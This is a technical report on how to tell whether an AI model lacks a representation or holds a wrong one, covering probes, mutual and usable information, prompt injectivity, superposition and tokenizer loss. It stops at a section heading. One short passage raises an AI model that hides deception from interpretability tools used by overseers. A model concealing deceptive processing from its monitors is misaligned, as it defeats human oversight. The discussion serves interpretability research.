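# Detecting What an AI Model Cannot Represent and What It Represents Wrongly

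## What it means to lack a representation and to have a wrong one

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Like other neural networks, it converts its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them many times to produce an answer. Suppose someone shows such a model a photograph of a red traffic light and asks what colour the light is, and the model answers "green", an example from *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026). The model may have had nothing inside it that distinguished this red light from a green one, or it may have had an internal state for the light's colour that took the wrong value on this photograph. These two faults produce the same answer but need very different repairs.

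### How a picture becomes an answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers, often several thousand, learned in training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists of numbers, called activations, from the lists it receives. A vision-language model also has a vision encoder, which cuts the image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A further step converts those lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as word embeddings. The model then processes the image and the question through the same layers.

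The information that the lamp is red has to last through the resizing of the photograph, the encoder, the conversion and dozens of layers, and then the last layers have to act on it.

A model's activation may be a list of four thousand numbers, and a property such as redness usually isn't stored in any single one. Researchers commonly assume that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each number in the list. The further an activation lies along the "red" direction, the more strongly the model represents red. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) credits Paul Smolensky with spelling out in 1986 the idea that concepts are linear structures in neural networks, and lists a large body of work on language models that relies on it. Some features don't fit this assumption.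 Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence store each symbol's identity in a direction and its position in the size of the vector, and some features of large language models need several dimensions. A tool that searches only for single directions can miss such features.

### Five explanations for "green"

Software shrinks a photograph to a standard size before it reaches the model. If the traffic signal is far away, the shrinking may average the lamp into its grey housing, so that photographs of a red light and a green one become the same array of numbers. This is *input loss*. The model computes everything from that array, so nothing inside it can differ between the two photographs, and further training cannot help. Fixing this requires a sharper image, a closer crop or another sensor. The term applies only when the arrays are identical. Greyscale photographs of red and green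 lights have no colour, but the red lamp is at the top of most upright signals, so the photographs still differ and a model could in principle get the answer right.

Now suppose the two photographs still differ when they reach the model, but no layer separates red lights from green ones in a form that a later layer could use. The model then has *no usable encoding* of the colour, though the pixel values may all still be spread across its activations. Training might produce such a model if the captions often mentioned traffic lights but rarely their colour. Fixing it requires training data in which the colour matters, or a better vision encoder. Both this case and input loss are blind spots, because the model has no representation of the light's colour.

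A model has an *unused encoding* when its activations contain information that it doesn't use to produce its answer. For example, a researcher can read "red" off the activations, but the model answers "green" because the layers that produce the answer draw on something else, perhaps on how often "green" follows "the traffic light is" in ordinary text. A new encoder would not help, because the fault lies in the route from activations to answer. One repair is to make the model give more weight to the part of the image that contains the lamp. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a researcher's ability to decode something from a model does not show that the model uses it.

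In a *misrepresentation*, the model has a state for the colour, the later layers rely on it, and it is right on most photographs. On this one its value is "green", maybe because the sun was low behind the signal or a green shop sign hung next to it. Changing the state alone to "red" would change the answer to "red". A lasting repair has to change the earlier layers that computed the wrong value, which probably means training on more photographs with the same difficulty.

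The remaining explanation, *measurement failure*, is a fault in the researcher's tool and does not cause the model's wrong answer. The model represents the colour but the tool cannot detect it, so an unused encoding or a misrepresentation looks like a blind spot. A researcher might then replace an encoder that was fine. Tools can also err in the other direction. Veikherman and colleagues warn that a probe (a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from activations) may predict the right colour from an incidental cue. A better tool fixes the measurement, but the model's actual fault still needs its own repair.

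Some evidence suggests that matching the repair to the fault helps. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, asked four vision-language models factual questions about pictured celebrities, landmarks, plants and animals, and sorted the wrong answers with follow-up questions. They asked whether the picture showed the correct subject and whether it showed each of three incorrect ones, and counted the subject as recognised only if the model answered all four questions correctly. If the model recognised the subject but still got the fact wrong, they asked again with the name spelled out ("What year was Tom Cruise born?" in place of "this actor"). They called the fact "unrecallable" if the model now answered correctly and "unknown" if it failed again. They made bad images by blurring and compressing good ones until recognition failed. They then trained probes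 to predict the type of failure before the model answered, and sent each question to the matching repair: a restored image, help with identification, a reworded question or an outside source of facts.

Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, but the experiment was a proof of concept, and presumably some of the gain comes simply from giving the model a fact it lacked. Vo and colleagues also stress that their types are products of their tests, not established causes. For example, a model may fail on a blurred photograph without any input loss in the strict sense, since a blurred red light and a blurred green one can still differ in their pixels.

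### What makes a state a representation

In machine learning, people often call any intermediate activation a "representation". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this usage is too broad to pick out anything useful. This definition would also make blind spots impossible, since a network produces activations for every image it receives.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes a stricter sense from the philosophy of cognitive science. She cuts a system *S* in two at some layer. The upstream part turns an input *s* into an activation *h(s)*, and the downstream part turns *h(s)* into an output. The activations for all the inputs of a task *D* make up a pattern, *h(D)*. Harding proposes that the pattern represents a property *Z* of the inputs if three conditions hold:

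- Information: *h(D)* bears information about *Z*.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform *D*.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for *h(s)* to misrepresent *Z* on some input *s* in *D*.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and stops short of calling them necessary and sufficient.

"Information" here means mutual information, *I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)*, which is the uncertainty about *Z* minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation *h* is known. It is a property of the joint distribution of *Z* and *h*, not of a single activation. Suppose a model is shown a hundred photographs, half of red lights and half of green, and has an internal state with two possible values. If the value matches the colour in 95 photographs, with the errors split evenly between the colours, the state carries about 0.71 bits out of a possible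 1. If it matches in 50, with the errors again split evenly, it carries no information, even though it is "right" half the time. If it matches in none, it carries the full bit, because swapping the two values gives the right colour for every photograph. Whether a value is wrong therefore depends on how the downstream layers read it, so calling a state mistaken requires first checking whether anything uses it.

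The third condition distinguishes a missing representation from a wrong one. Harding says that a pattern fails to represent a property when it bears no information about it. A pattern misrepresents a property when it does bear that information, but the downstream part uses a particular activation as a sign of something false. If the later layers use the state that matched in 95 photographs, its five misses are misrepresentations. The uninformative state's fifty misses are not, because that state never represented the colour.

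Without the third condition, one could always redescribe the state so that it came out correct. If the state stood for "green, or red with the sun behind it", the error on the sunlit photograph would count as a missing concept instead of a wrong representation. (How to justify the simpler description, "green", is part of an old puzzle about how content can be wrong at all.) Diagnosing the traffic-light error therefore requires knowing how the state behaves on many other photographs.

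Harding attaches a test to each condition. For Information, a researcher trains a probe and checks that it succeeds. For Use, the researcher removes the information from the activation, leaves everything else alone, and checks for the expected drop in performance. For misrepresentation on a given input, the researcher puts in the correct value and checks for an improvement. In her example, BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, setting its state for that word's part of speech to "noun" must raise the probability it gives to "grammatical". This test can only be run if the model has a state for parts of speech.

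Yetman keeps conditions close to Information and Use but rejects the third. He imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways can navigate well with it. Another driver has an accurate map but reads it with the compass reversed and reliably gets lost. He argues that accuracy on its own therefore explains neither success nor failure, and should not be a criterion for being a representation.

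The reversed compass seems a fair point, and it suggests a fault that the five explanations do not quite cover. The state correctly has the value "red", and the later layers rely on it but turn it into the wrong word. In that model, the layers that read the state need repair. But the argument does not show that states cannot be wrong. Yetman's bad map is wrong about the side streets whether or not anyone drives down them, and sorting errors only requires that states can be wrong in this way. Harding allows in the revised version of her paper that a wrong state will usually, though not always, make performance worse.

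### Errors that more labels cannot fix

An earlier scheme sorts errors by what it would take to remove them. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, considers a person who teaches a machine to classify objects by giving it labelled examples and features. A feature in his sense is a function, chosen by the teacher, that turns an object into a number. He distinguishes four types of error:

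- A mislabeling error starts with a training example that has the wrong label.
- A representation error occurs when no classifier that the machine could learn from these features gets all the training labels right.
- A learner error occurs when such a classifier exists and the learning procedure settles on a different one, for instance because a penalty on large weights favours it.
- A boundary error concerns an object outside the training set, and disappears when the teacher adds that object with its correct label and retrains.

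To prove that these types of error cover every case, we can start with an error on a training example. Suppose all the labels are correct. If some learnable classifier fits them, the error is a learner error. Otherwise, it is a representation error. For an error on an object outside the training set, we can add the object with its correct label and retrain. If the new classifier fits every training example, the original error was a boundary error. If it doesn't, the argument for training examples applies.

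For the traffic light, this means adding the photograph to the training set with the label "red" and retraining. If the answer changes to "red", one more label was enough. But if the features record only the height and shape of the signal, retraining cannot work, because a green light of the same height and shape gets the same numbers. Meek calls this feature-blindness. With a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, one red and one green photograph with identical features are enough to expose it. A person still has to look at the photographs, because identical numbers with different labels could also mean that somebody labelled one photograph wrongly, and Meek shows that no automatic procedure can tell these two cases apart in general.

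Meek's scheme only partly applies to current models. In the scheme, a teacher supplies the features, but a neural network learns its own, so additional labels can lead it to learn a missing feature. Input loss is therefore the only fault listed earlier that more labels cannot fix. The scheme also has no obvious category for an unused encoding. The closest is learner error, since the model had the information needed for a right answer but did not learn to use it.

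### No cat in the picture, no notion of cat

"The concept is absent" can mean that a photograph contains no cat or that a model has no representation of cats. A researcher who searches the model's activations for signs of a cat may find nothing in either case. But the two conditions are nearly opposite, because a model can hardly register that a cat is missing unless it has some way to detect cats.

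Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show how image classifiers can encode the absence of a concept. By their definition, a neuron does this if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. In their simplest trained example, a two-layer network learns to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" gets a positive connection from a channel that reacts to red and blue and a negative connection from a channel that reacts to green, so the network uses a green detector to detect the absence of green.

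Larger networks do the same. For each unit in the final layer of VGG19, a standard image classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen for their suppressing effect lowered it to 0.94. In the examples they show, the suppressing patches came from similar classes. For example, a unit that supports "Border Collie" loses activation when parts of a Leonberger appear.

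A model's answers can depend on such absences. In another experiment, the team trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it, and penalised the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The network still treated a missing patch as evidence that a lesion was malignant. When the team put patches beside the malignant lesions, the network classified only 17% of them correctly, compared with 43% when the team also penalised it for using the patch's absence as evidence.

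A model may show no sign of a cat because the picture contains none or because the model cannot represent cats. Adding cats to a range of photographs distinguishes the two cases, since only a model that represents cats will respond to them as a category. The result can depend on where activations are measured. Many networks set negative activations to zero, and after that step a unit that a cat suppresses can give the same reading as a unit that cats don't affect.

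*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the hope that inspecting a model's internals will reveal unsafe processing that does not show in its behaviour. An overseer who looks for signs of deception and finds none needs to know whether the model lacks the concept, has it but is not using it, or is using it in a form that the tool cannot read.

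## What theory says about lost information and unreadable information

A model can lack a representation of something because the information is gone, or because it survives in a form that no part of the model can read. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, describes the first case exactly but doesn't cover the second, because it doesn't account for how much computation is needed to read a code.

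### Computation cannot add information

The mutual information *I(Z;R) = H(Z) − H(Z|R)* is how much knowing a model's activations *R* reduces uncertainty about a property *Z*, such as the colour of a traffic light. The uncertainty *H(Z)*, called entropy, is *−Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)*, summed over the possible values of *Z*. It is one bit when half the lights are red and half are green.

No computation can raise this number, by a theorem called the data processing inequality: *I(Z;f(R)) ≤ I(Z;R)* for any function *f*. Each layer of a model computes its activations from the layer before, so no layer can hold more information about the lamp than the pixel array, which holds zero bits after input loss.

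Processing can also lose nothing. A function that never sends two inputs to the same output is reversible, at least on paper, so its output holds all the information in its input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT and to grammatical facts, such as that "love" is the subject of "love is blind" but the object of "greed can blind love". They assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same activations. Writing *S* for the sentence and applying the inequality twice, they got

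*I(Z;S) ≥ I(Z;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Z;S)*

The first and last terms are equal, so the middle terms must equal them too. BERT's activations therefore hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does.

The proof does not depend on training, so a BERT with random weights would hold as much information as a trained one, provided it also gave different sentences different activations. By this measure, a language model could never lack information about anything in its text. Pimentel and colleagues accepted the awkward conclusion that searching activations for syntax makes no sense if information is measured this way.

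They also argued that researchers estimating mutual information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Any probe gives a lower bound, *H(Z)* minus the probe's average error in bits, and a better probe gives a tighter one. The bound can be loose. In their measurements for six of eleven languages, BERT's activations appeared to hold less information about parts of speech than fastText, a list of fixed word vectors that ignores context. That is impossible in theory, because the activations determine the word and the word determines its vector. With limited training data, the probes had learned less from BERT's activations than from fastText's vectors.

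Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text has, because the definition allows unlimited computation, including breaking the cipher. Replacing every sentence with a unique integer would also lose no information, but nobody would say the integers represent syntax as BERT does. The two groups disagreed less than this suggests, since Pimentel and colleagues had themselves urged researchers to find a rigorous measure of "ease of extraction", though they did not offer one.

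### Different prompts get different states

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that a model represents different sentences differently. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. In these networks, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, and the model predicts the next token from the final layer's activations at the last token, the "last-token state". The theorem is that two different prompts have different last-token states with probability one over the random choice of starting weights.

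The proof has three steps. The first is to show that the last-token state is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are the smooth activation functions in many language models. If a real-analytic function is zero throughout some region of weights, it is zero everywhere.

The second step treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the weights. This function is also real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A single setting of the weights that gives the prompts different states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, one can switch off everything except that token's embedding and position. If they differ earlier, one can set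 an attention head, which moves information between tokens, to copy from the first place where they differ. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once.

The third step shows that training does not push the weights onto the bad set. One step of gradient descent replaces the weights *θ* with *θ − η∇L(θ)*, where *L* is the training loss and *η* is the step size. This map can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it does not flatten it except on another set with no volume, so it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set with none. The same holds for any finite number of steps.

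Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states, counting any distance below one millionth as a collision. They found none. The closest two states in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

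The result fails if two vocabulary entries have exactly the same embedding, because swapping one for the other then changes nothing inside the model. This would take deliberate engineering or a very unlikely accident. The proof also doesn't cover quantization, which rounds a model's weights to a few bits to save memory, because rounding is not a smooth operation. Nikolaou and colleagues tested models with weights rounded to four and eight bits and found no collisions in those either.

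They conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is true of mutual information, but it is less reassuring than it may seem, because the theorem also holds for an untrained network. The theorem guarantees that a difference exists, but not that the difference is large or that anything can read it.

A method for recovering prompts from activations shows how much computation it can take to read the information they contain. The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so the method tries vocabulary entries there until one reproduces the observed activations, then repeats this for each later position. It recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the activations at every position, and it reruns the model for each guess, which a later layer of the same model cannot do.

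Recovering text from the last-token state alone is much harder. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several language models and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from that state. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the second network got 35% of the tokens right in 16-token passages and 5% in 512-token passages. A small transformer that Badger trained to predict the next token scored 5.0% on the longer passages, hardly better than the same network with random weights (4.7%). A transformer trained to reproduce its input scored 33.5%, so the method can recover information that is stored accessibly. A larger decoder with more training might recover more, but this serious attempt recovered far less than the last-token state holds in theory.

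### How close two states can be

The theorem covers only what happens after the input becomes tokens, so it does not apply to information lost earlier. For example, shrinking an image can average a lamp's pixels with those of its housing, and a tokenizer can replace a character with a generic "unknown" token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave models of images and music as an open problem.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that some pairs of prompts have last-token states that become arbitrarily close as the prompts grow longer. Each pair is a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated. The proof assumes that the model's information about a token's position fades with distance.

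Attention can lose information because it takes weighted averages. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token in a string of one 0 and fifty 1s. The average is 50/51, or about 0.98039. Adding another 1 at the end makes it 51/52, or about 0.98077. Many models store activations in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, whose values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. Both averages round to 251/256, so this head's output is the same for both strings.

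Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the 1s in two strings, one of which had an extra 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the final states was close to the limit of the machine's precision. The states took longer to converge when the strings had varied digits. In a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the states apart. A larger model, Gemini 1.5, began to make mistakes on a related task at about 300 digits. When asked for the last digit of a row of 1s ending in 0, it answered "one".

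These results are compatible with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, because a distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it. They are also compatible with the collision tests, which used ordinary text and code, where long runs of one digit are rare. But at finite precision some prompts have to collide. In general, the number of distinguishable states is at most the number of levels each coordinate can take, raised to the power of the number of coordinates (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than states. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so the count does not show that two sensible texts collide.

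When rounding makes the last-token states of two prompts identical, the information is lost inside the model rather than in the input, because the model received different tokens. No change to the final layer's weights could then make the model answer the two prompts differently, but adding commas to the prompt might.

### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a measure of the kind that Pimentel and colleagues had asked for. It begins with a set *V* of permitted readers. Each reader *f* takes the activations and gives a probability for every possible value of *Z*. A reader that gave the true value a probability of *q* pays a penalty of *−log₂ q* bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. The definitions are then

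- *H_V(Z|R)*: the lowest average penalty that readers in *V* can achieve, or come arbitrarily close to, when they see the activations;
- *H_V(Z)*: the same when they see nothing;
- *I_V(R→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|R)*: the usable information.

Xu and colleagues require that a reader can always ignore the activations, so usable information is never negative. Usable information equals mutual information if *V* contains every possible function, but it can be far lower if *V* is smaller. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but they contain almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break it. Decrypting the messages creates usable information, so this measure does not obey the data processing inequality. It should not, because a deep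 network's layers are useful for making information easier to read, even though they cannot add any in Shannon's sense.

A much simpler code can defeat a weak reader. Take two fair, independent bits *a* and *b*, and let *Z* be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This is the exclusive-or function. If the activations are just the pair *(a,b)*, they determine *Z*, so the mutual information is one full bit. Now consider a linear reader, which computes a score *s = w₁a + w₂b + c* and converts it into a probability of "different" with the logistic function *1/(1 + e^−s)*. Its penalty is *log₂(1 + e^s)* when the bits match and *log₂(1 + e^−s)* when they differ. Each of the four equally likely cases therefore costs *log₂(1 + e^x)*, with these values of *x*:

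| *a* | *b* | Correct answer | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | same | *c* |
| 0 | 1 | different | *−w₂ − c* |
| 1 | 0 | different | *−w₁ − c* |
| 1 | 1 | same | *w₁ + w₂ + c* |

The four values of *x* add up to zero whatever the weights are, so their average is zero. The curve *log₂(1 + e^x)* bends upwards, so its average over the four cases is at least its value at *x* = 0, which is *log₂ 2*, or one bit. A reader that ignores the activations and always answers "50%" also has a loss of one bit, so the linear reader's usable information is exactly zero.

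If the next layer's activations include the product *ab*, a linear reader can recover the whole bit, since *Z = a + b − 2ab*. The usable information rises from zero to one bit, while the mutual information stays the same. A change in representation can also make information harder to read without losing any. Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, notes that replacing a stored pair *(a,b)* with *(a differs from b, b)* loses nothing but makes *a* harder to read.

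The result depends on how one scores the reader. A linear rule that answers "different" whenever at least one bit is 1 gets three of the four cases right, so a researcher who measured only its 75% accuracy might conclude that the concept is partly represented. The logistic reader can't get usable information from that rule, because any weights that assign high probability to the three right answers assign even higher probability to the wrong one.

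Usable information is also easier to estimate. For a fixed set of readers, Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the estimate from *N* examples and the true value. The gap typically shrinks in proportion to *1/√N* and grows with the variety of the readers. A more varied set is less likely to miss a complicated code, but it needs more labelled examples before a low score is reliable.

### Choosing the reader

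Any claim that a concept is absent from a model's activations is thus incomplete unless it specifies the set of readers. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of set as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the concept, and deliberately do not recommend one as correct.

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) compares rival principles for choosing a probe. Some researchers prefer linear probes, because a network's final layer is linear and the earlier layers presumably prepare information for it. Others want the most powerful probe, to find all the information present. A third group wants the simplest probe that still performs well, to avoid crediting the model with something the probe computed. Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe should have the same form as the component of the model that would use the information. The probe's score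 then estimates how much information that component *could* extract.

They tried this with attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that handle several words at once. They estimated that an average English sentence holds 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree, and a probe built like an attention head extracted up to 28.0 of them from BERT. A more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier work, extracted only 23, so the earlier design had understated what the heads could use. The probe did not score as high on an untrained network of the same design, although both networks have the same mutual information according to the information-theoretic argument.

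However, when BERT's own trained heads replaced the probe, none of them produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The heads may each handle part of the syntax, or they may not use syntax in this way at all. The matched probe sets an upper limit on how much encoded information the heads use, and BERT may not use all the information within that limit.

Matching the probe to one component seems right for questions about that component, but a claim that the model has a blind spot covers all the later layers. In the exclusive-or example, a probe that copies the model's linear final layer cannot recover the exclusive-or from *(a,b)*, although a layer in between might compute the product. To show that the model cannot use some information, the probe would have to be as capable as all the remaining layers together. Testing what an outsider could learn from stored activations requires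 an even stronger probe. Linear probes do have one advantage: researchers can provably erase everything a linear probe could use, although other methods might still recover the concept.

A low score can also result from the comparison a researcher chooses. Hewitt and colleagues imagine activations that record a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't settle it. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on these activations scores lower than a probe on the word's identity, and the activations seem to contain little grammatical information. They propose giving the probe both the word and the activations, then measuring the improvement over the word alone. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the usual comparison showed part-of-speech information fading in later layers. The new comparison showed that only the information already available from the word itself was fading.

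### Why training leaves concepts out

None of this explains why a model would fail to encode something that was in its training data. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to solve. Each network compresses a list *x* of features into a shorter list *h = Wx* and is trained to reconstruct *x* as *ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss multiplies each feature's squared error by that feature's importance. After training, a feature may have its own dimension, share dimensions with other features (superposition), or not be represented at all.

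The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Let each feature be 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The first has importance 1, the second has importance 0.1, and the bias *b* is zero. Consider two ways to use the single number *h*:

- Drop the second feature, so *h = x₁*. The first feature comes back perfectly. The second always comes back as 0, which is wrong with probability *p*, at an average cost of 0.1*p*.
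- Store the two in opposite directions, so *h = x₁ − x₂*. A positive *h* means the first feature is on and a negative *h* means the second is. The only failure is when both are on. Then *h* is 0 and both come back as 0, at an average cost of (1 + 0.1)*p²*, or 1.1*p²*.

| *p* | Cost of dropping the second feature | Cost of storing both | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.044 | drop it |
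| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.00275 | keep it |

The two costs are equal at *p* = 1/11. Shi and colleagues work through the same case with two equally important features and find that storing both is better when *p* is below 1/2. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, so the exact thresholds differ.

The network drops the second feature when it is common and keeps it when it is rare because *p* is the frequency of both features, and sharing adds to the loss only when both are on. If we give them separate frequencies *p₁* and *p₂*, dropping the second feature adds 0.1*p₂* to the loss and sharing adds 1.1*p₁p₂*. The frequency *p₂* cancels out when we compare the two, so the network should keep the second feature whenever *p₁* is below 1/11. Whether a feature survives therefore depends on how much it matters to the loss and how often the feature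 it shares with is on. In the earlier example, captions that mention traffic lights but rarely their colour would give colour a low importance.

With more features, a network can drop a feature because it is rare. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five equally important features in two dimensions, and it arranged them as a pentagon. When they made one feature rare enough, its vector collapsed to zero and the other four rearranged themselves into two opposite pairs.

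Larger toy networks can drop many features at once. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a network had to fit 32 features of steadily decreasing importance into 8 dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time. It represented the 22 most important features well and dropped the other 10 completely, although nothing in the set-up specified a cut-off. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes networks that drop some features even when all of them are equally important.

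Toy networks are trained to copy a list of features fixed in advance, whereas a language model learns to predict text. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. The toy networks show that leaving a concept out can be the best use of limited space, but researchers cannot use them to predict which concepts a particular model has left out.

According to the theorem that different prompts get different states, exact collisions between prompts have zero probability, but a network can still drop features. If a feature's vector is exactly zero, *h* holds no information about it. If the vector is merely tiny, so that *h = x₁ − 0.000001x₂*, then in exact arithmetic *h* still determines both features and the mutual information is complete. In practice this network has dropped the feature too, because rounding or a little noise removes the contribution of *x₂*.

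A network can keep a feature and still represent it wrongly on some inputs. When both features in the two-feature network are on, *h* is 0, just as when both are off, so no reader, however powerful, can distinguish the two inputs using only *h*. This is a misrepresentation by this report's definitions because the network has a state for the second feature and uses it, but on this input that state is "off". At *p* = 0.05, this happens in one of every twenty cases where the second feature is on. Fixing it would take another dimension or a different encoding.

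A linear probe would make both features look half missing from the same network, even though the network reconstructs them almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear probe of *h = x₁ − x₂* explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A probe that applies a ReLU explains about 95% at *p* = 0.05, and approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

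## What the input path removes: tokenizers, image encoders and missing senses

Before an input reaches a model's first layer, ordinary software cuts text into tokens, shrinks images and sometimes transcribes speech. Anyone who has this software can run two different inputs through it and compare the results. If the resulting numbers are identical, the software has removed the difference between the inputs, which is input loss. This check needs no probe or labelled examples. Preprocessing is the only stage where a person can prove by inspection that information is absent, and the proof covers only the pair of inputs tested.

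### How a tokenizer loses text

A tokenizer passes each token to the model as a whole number, the token's position in the vocabulary. It usually works in four stages:

- Normalization makes the text more uniform, for example by lower-casing it, stripping accents or replacing unusual characters with common ones.
- Splitting cuts the text into rough words at spaces and punctuation.
- Vocabulary lookup builds each word from pieces in the vocabulary. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and merges neighbouring pairs in a fixed order, which it learned from a sample of text.
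- A fallback deals with words that the vocabulary cannot build. Older tokenizers replace the whole word with a single "unknown" token. Newer ones spell it out in bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text.

Normalization alone can make different texts identical. Lower-casing turns "They sent US troops" and "They sent us troops" into the same list of numbers. Some tokenizers replace a superscript 2 with an ordinary 2, so 10² becomes 102. The model then has only the surrounding text to indicate which was meant.

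The unknown token can remove whole words, leaving only a marker that a word was there. Multilingual BERT, which Google trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias, uses this token to replace any word it cannot build from the pieces in its vocabulary. If it can build neither the Amharic word for "church" nor the one for "Ethiopians", both become the same token, and sentences that differ only in that word become identical inputs.

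In *UNKs Everywhere* (2020), Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each language, they built a separate vocabulary from text in that language, then counted the entries that multilingual BERT's tokenizer could not build from its own pieces. The share was 86% for Amharic, 85% for Divehi, 79% for Khmer, 75% for Sinhala and 66% for Tibetan. It was zero for English and Chinese. Across languages, the share correlated at −0.80 with the model's accuracy at recognising names. This correlation doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the model also had no training in the five worst-affected scripts.

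Chau and Smith (2021), in *Specializing Multilingual Language Models*, came closer to separating the two causes. They trained multilingual BERT further on Wikipedia articles in Uyghur, a language missing from its original training data. Its accuracy at labelling parts of speech rose only from 78.1% to 79.9%. When they repeated the training after adding the 99 word pieces that replaced the most unknown tokens, accuracy reached 91.5%. In Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, the extra pieces made no difference. The training data was the same with and without the new pieces, so most of the Uyghur improvement must have come from giving the model words it had previously received as unknown tokens.

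SciBERT is an English-only version of BERT for scientific papers. In *Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too*, Ebrahimi and Church (2024) found that its tokenizer turned about 93% of the tokens in Chinese abstracts into unknowns, and over 60% in Korean, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. A multilingual model's tokenizer produced at most 2.98% unknowns in any language. When most of an abstract is unknown, the model has to rely on whatever is left, often numbers and names in Latin letters.

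The output may not show that characters were lost. Ebrahimi and Church found that Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, had summarised a Japanese paper on ants and aphids in a citrus orchard as the case of a five-year-old boy with encephalitis. However, the summary came from a different English-only model, and a lack of training in Japanese might explain the error just as well as lost characters.

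### What byte-level tokenizers fixed

Tokenizers now rarely need an unknown token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces the design of most current tokenizers to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose tokenizer works on bytes. UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, uses only 243 of the 256 possible byte values, so a vocabulary that includes those 243 can express any text in any script without an unknown token.

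A tokenizer loses nothing if its tokens can always be decoded into exactly the original text, because two texts with the same tokens must then be the same text. Byte-level tokenizers meet this condition as long as they skip normalization, and the theorem that different prompts get different states then applies. The remaining collisions come from normalization and from other software around the tokenizer. For example, a program that cuts off documents at a maximum length can give the model identical input for two contracts that differ only on the last page.

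Reading text as bytes prevents input loss, but the model still has to learn the language. A word in a rare script arrives as a long string of bytes that the model has seldom seen together, and without more training the model may have no usable encoding of the word's meaning.

### Letters are hidden, not lost

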